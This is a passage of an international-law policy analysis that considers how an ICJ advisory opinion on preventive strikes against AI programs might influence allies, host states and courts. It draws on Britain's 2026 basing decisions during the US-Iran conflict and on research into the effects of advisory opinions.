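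On 20 March the government extended the permission to sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Fighting resumed in July, after the April ceasefire. The South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026) described a new American request, made while Trump was threatening Iran's civilian infrastructure. Andy Burnham, who had just replaced Starmer, approved it on the same "defensive" terms, according to a Bloomberg report in The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*. An American B-1 bomber based at Fairford attacked Iran later that week, and Iran called Britain an "accomplice", according to the Morning Star's *Burnham urged to do the ‘right thing’* (2026).

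### How much the legal advice mattered

Legal advice limited both British decisions by ruling out help with the first strikes and shaping what the Americans asked for next. According to The Spectator's defence source, the head of the armed forces, with Hermer's help, explained to the Americans what was legally possible, and "the request became the art of the possible".

Politics also mattered. Some ministers disliked Trump or doubted that helping the United States would help their party. The foreign secretary thought talks with Iran were making progress. Starmer doubted that bombing could change a regime and told Parliament that British action needed a lawful basis, a viable plan and a national interest, according to Hansard's *Middle East Debate* (2026). He might have refused on the last two grounds alone. The reversal on 1 March followed furious complaints from Gulf allies as well as a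 change in the facts.

The legal explanation is stronger than a purely political one because Britain had taken a similar position before under different leaders, which party politics cannot easily explain. In 2012 a Conservative-led government reportedly turned down American requests to use British bases for a build-up against Iran. Reason's *U.S. Request to Use Bases On U.K. Territory* (2012) says the government cited the attorney general's advice that a pre-emptive strike could be illegal. The Ministerial Code also requires British ministers to comply with international law.

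None of this depended on an advisory opinion. Britain's lawyers already accepted force against an imminent attack and rejected it against a more distant threat, so an opinion to the same effect would have told them little. It could still have made their advice harder to replace. Rozenberg reports in *UK will defend its allies* that David Wolfson, the opposition's shadow attorney general, disputed Hermer's presumed advice and argued that international law ought to offer a way to restrain regimes like Iran's. A prime minister who wanted to say yes could appoint a lawyer with Wolfson's views, but that lawyer would find them harder to defend if the Court had just rejected preventive force by a large majority.

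### Allies asked to help against an AI program

If the United States planned to bomb a Chinese data centre and asked an Asian or European ally for airfields, overflight or intelligence, the ally's lawyers would worry about two rules. A state can share responsibility for another's unlawful act if it knowingly helps, and under the General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another use its territory for aggression against a third. Lawyers disagree about how far the second rule reaches. Just Security applies it to basing quite directly, while Chatham House thinks merely lending a base may not be enough.

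An opinion would give government lawyers a short, authoritative text to show a minister. It would help most in governments that had no settled position on preventive force, or that wanted to refuse support for a strike and needed a reason Washington might accept. Chatham House points out that states routinely deny their bases, and even airspace, to controversial operations. In those cases an opinion might affect the reasons states give more than their decision to refuse.

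Intelligence is a weaker point of control than airfields. An ally can see bombers leave its runway, but it may have shared satellite images or intercepted messages long before anyone chose a target. Governments do sometimes withhold intelligence. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal, though the United States disputed the report. A government that wanted to stay out of strikes on AI programs would have to attach conditions to its intelligence early.

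Refusing a base may not prevent an attack. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back without using British airfields. Refusals by allies would also restrain some states more than others. The United States relies on many allies that have independent legal advisers and critical parliaments, while China has fewer such allies and could attack from its own territory. American opponents of a request could fairly complain if the opinion restricted mainly their side.

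### States that host data centres

A country that hosts another country's AI infrastructure has the clearest interest in an opinion, because it might be bombed over a decision it did not make. This happened to the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres there. They did not need the Court's help to win support, since the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks within two weeks. They could not expect the same from the Council if the attacker had a veto, so an opinion would be worth much more to them in that case.

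A host state could use the opinion before any attack, to ask allies for air defence or to insist that a foreign company disclose what it is training. The host might also keep military work out of a commercial site. Just Security argues that Gulf states that let the United States attack Iran from their territory exposed the American assets there to lawful self-defence. A host that wants the full protection of an opinion on peacetime strikes should therefore avoid taking part in another state's war.

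But an opinion does not stop missiles. Investors deciding where to build would probably look at a country's air defences and alliances first.

### Domestic courts

Besides the Dutch court in the Bonaire case, courts in Canada and France cited the climate opinion within a year, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026). National courts would use an opinion on AI strikes less readily, because judges in most countries leave decisions about war to the government.

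English cases show how difficult it would be to rely on an advisory opinion in a domestic court. In December 2002 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked the High Court to rule that a UN resolution did not authorise an invasion of Iraq, and the judges declined to decide. The next year protesters broke into RAF Fairford to disrupt American bombers, and argued that they were preventing a crime of aggression. The House of Lords held in 2006 that aggression was not a crime under English domestic law. An advisory opinion would not have changed that reasoning, because the judges already accepted that aggression was a crime in international law.

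Courts could have more influence on issues peripheral to the strikes, such as when a campaign group challenges an export licence for targeting equipment or demands the release of legal advice. An opinion on the third draft question from the previous section, on states' duties to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, would also be more useful to litigants because it concerns domestic regulation.

### The cost of justifying a strike

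Powerful states still feel a need to justify their wars in legal terms. The White House told Congress that the 2026 strikes protected American forces, the American homeland and allies including Israel. Israel's defence minister called them "preemptive". But according to DAWN, Pentagon officials acknowledged to congressional staff that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first.

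Because those arguments were weak, the United States began the war without two useful bases and had to narrow its request to get them. That was not enough to stop the attack, and the leaders of Canada and Australia supported it anyway. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said it was not the time to lecture allies and dismissed international law as having relatively little effect.

A clear opinion would make a preventive strike somewhat harder to justify. The attacker could no longer say that the law on such strikes was unsettled, so it would have to claim that an attack against it was imminent and produce evidence. For a strike on an unfinished AI model, that evidence might not exist. The attacker might lie, but other governments would know what evidence to ask for.

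### Sabotage, survival and secret evidence

A state that wants to stop a rival while avoiding these consequences can act covertly. It can corrupt a training run without using a foreign runway, and it doesn't need to justify itself publicly if nobody can prove who did it. An opinion on missile strikes could therefore push governments towards sabotage. That would be an improvement if it spared the people working in the targeted buildings, but it would also make the rivalry harder to monitor and leave much of MAIM intact.

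Leaders who believe that a rival is about to gain permanent control over them are unlikely to wait for a court, so the opinion would have the least influence on the most important strikes. It might still influence states that did not think their own survival was at stake, which is why the ally's decision matters more than the attacker's. But allies could also come to fear a rival's superintelligence, and their lawyers might then conclude that the threat was imminent.

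An ally would also have trouble checking the facts. British ministers in 2026 could see Iranian missiles landing in the Gulf, so a ruling on principle would have been easy to apply. The evidence about an AI program would probably come from the government that wanted to attack. Starmer justified his caution by citing Iraq, where Britain had gone to war in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. An advisory opinion could not establish whether the intelligence was true, but if it required proof of an imminent attack, an ally would have a reason to ask for more than a briefing.

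The hardest objection to requesting an opinion is that it might help attackers. If the Court said that states may use force against an imminent attack, governments would start describing their targets that way. Britain's distinction between offensive and defensive strikes began as a limit and became the basis for permitting more and more. Just Security notes that the same American bases, command systems and intelligence serve both kinds of strike, and that a missile factory can be a target of either. The problem would be worse with a data centre that ran cyberattacks against an ally while training an advanced model, because the attacker could call its destruction defensive and stop the training too.

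This is another reason to ask the Court only about preventive strikes, but it does not make a request pointless, since governments already use such categories without the Court's help.

### Research on the effects of advisory opinions

Research on the effects of advisory opinions consists mainly of case studies, and no one seems to have systematically compared what governments did after an opinion with what they would have done without it. In *How Do States React to Advisory Opinions?*, Sthoeger finds that states' responses have been inconsistent from the start. After a 1949 opinion on the UN's right to claim compensation, Israel paid the organisation for the assassination of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte. But after the Court said in 1948 that states should judge applicants for UN membership only by the Charter's criteria, some continued to use their votes as a bargaining tool. Britain,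 sometimes with France and the United States, also kept vetoing Security Council draft resolutions on Namibia after the 1971 opinion.

Sthoeger, who has worked for Britain on the Chagos case, concludes that an opinion can support a particular reading of the law and induce states to adopt it, but that its role in their decisions is hard to establish. He wrote in 2023, before Britain signed the Chagos treaty, which is the best evidence that an opinion can influence a great power. That result took six years and remains incomplete, whereas a strike on an AI program would take minutes.

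The climate opinion is too recent for firm conclusions about its effect. Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, found after nine months that concrete policy advances had been limited. Courts had responded sooner than governments, which is a bad sign for an opinion on AI strikes, a subject that courts tend to avoid.

Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, argues that how the Court obtained jurisdiction is a poor guide to whether the losing state complies. If that is right, a state's objection that it never consented may matter less after the Court has ruled than while the case is being heard. But Llamzon studied binding judgments, so the finding may not apply to advisory opinions.

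Survey experiments test another route, public opinion. People support a policy less when they learn that it breaks international law. Learning that an international court has confirmed the breach seems to reduce support a little further, but the extra effect is often too small to distinguish from chance. Americans also think less of the Court when they learn that a Chinese judge cast the deciding vote against the United States. A closely divided opinion on AI strikes would be easy to discredit in this way, which is another reason to ask a question whose answer most of the judges can agree on.

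### Signs of influence

The written statements that governments file with the Court would provide a baseline for judging the opinion's effect. If a government claimed a right to preventive strikes in its statement and later dropped the claim, the opinion would be a plausible cause. If it had rejected such strikes all along, its support for the opinion would be little evidence that the opinion had changed its position.

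| Possible sign | What would make it convincing |
|---|---|
| An ally refuses a base or overflight for a strike on an AI facility and cites the opinion | It had granted similar requests before |
| A basing or intelligence agreement excludes preventive strikes | The attacker's government accepts a real loss of freedom |
| Military manuals or attorneys general adopt the Court's rule | The text changes an earlier position |
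| An attacker reports a strike to the Security Council with evidence of an imminent attack | It delayed or cancelled other strikes that lacked such evidence |
| A great power stops threatening strikes on AI programs | It does not replace the threats with covert sabotage |

The last row would be the hardest to verify, because a successful secret operation looks like an accident. Refusals may also stay hidden. An ally that privately refuses a request has no reason to embarrass the United States by announcing it, and the public learned of Britain's deliberations in 2026 largely through leaks. Historians may find the best evidence decades later in government lawyers' advice.
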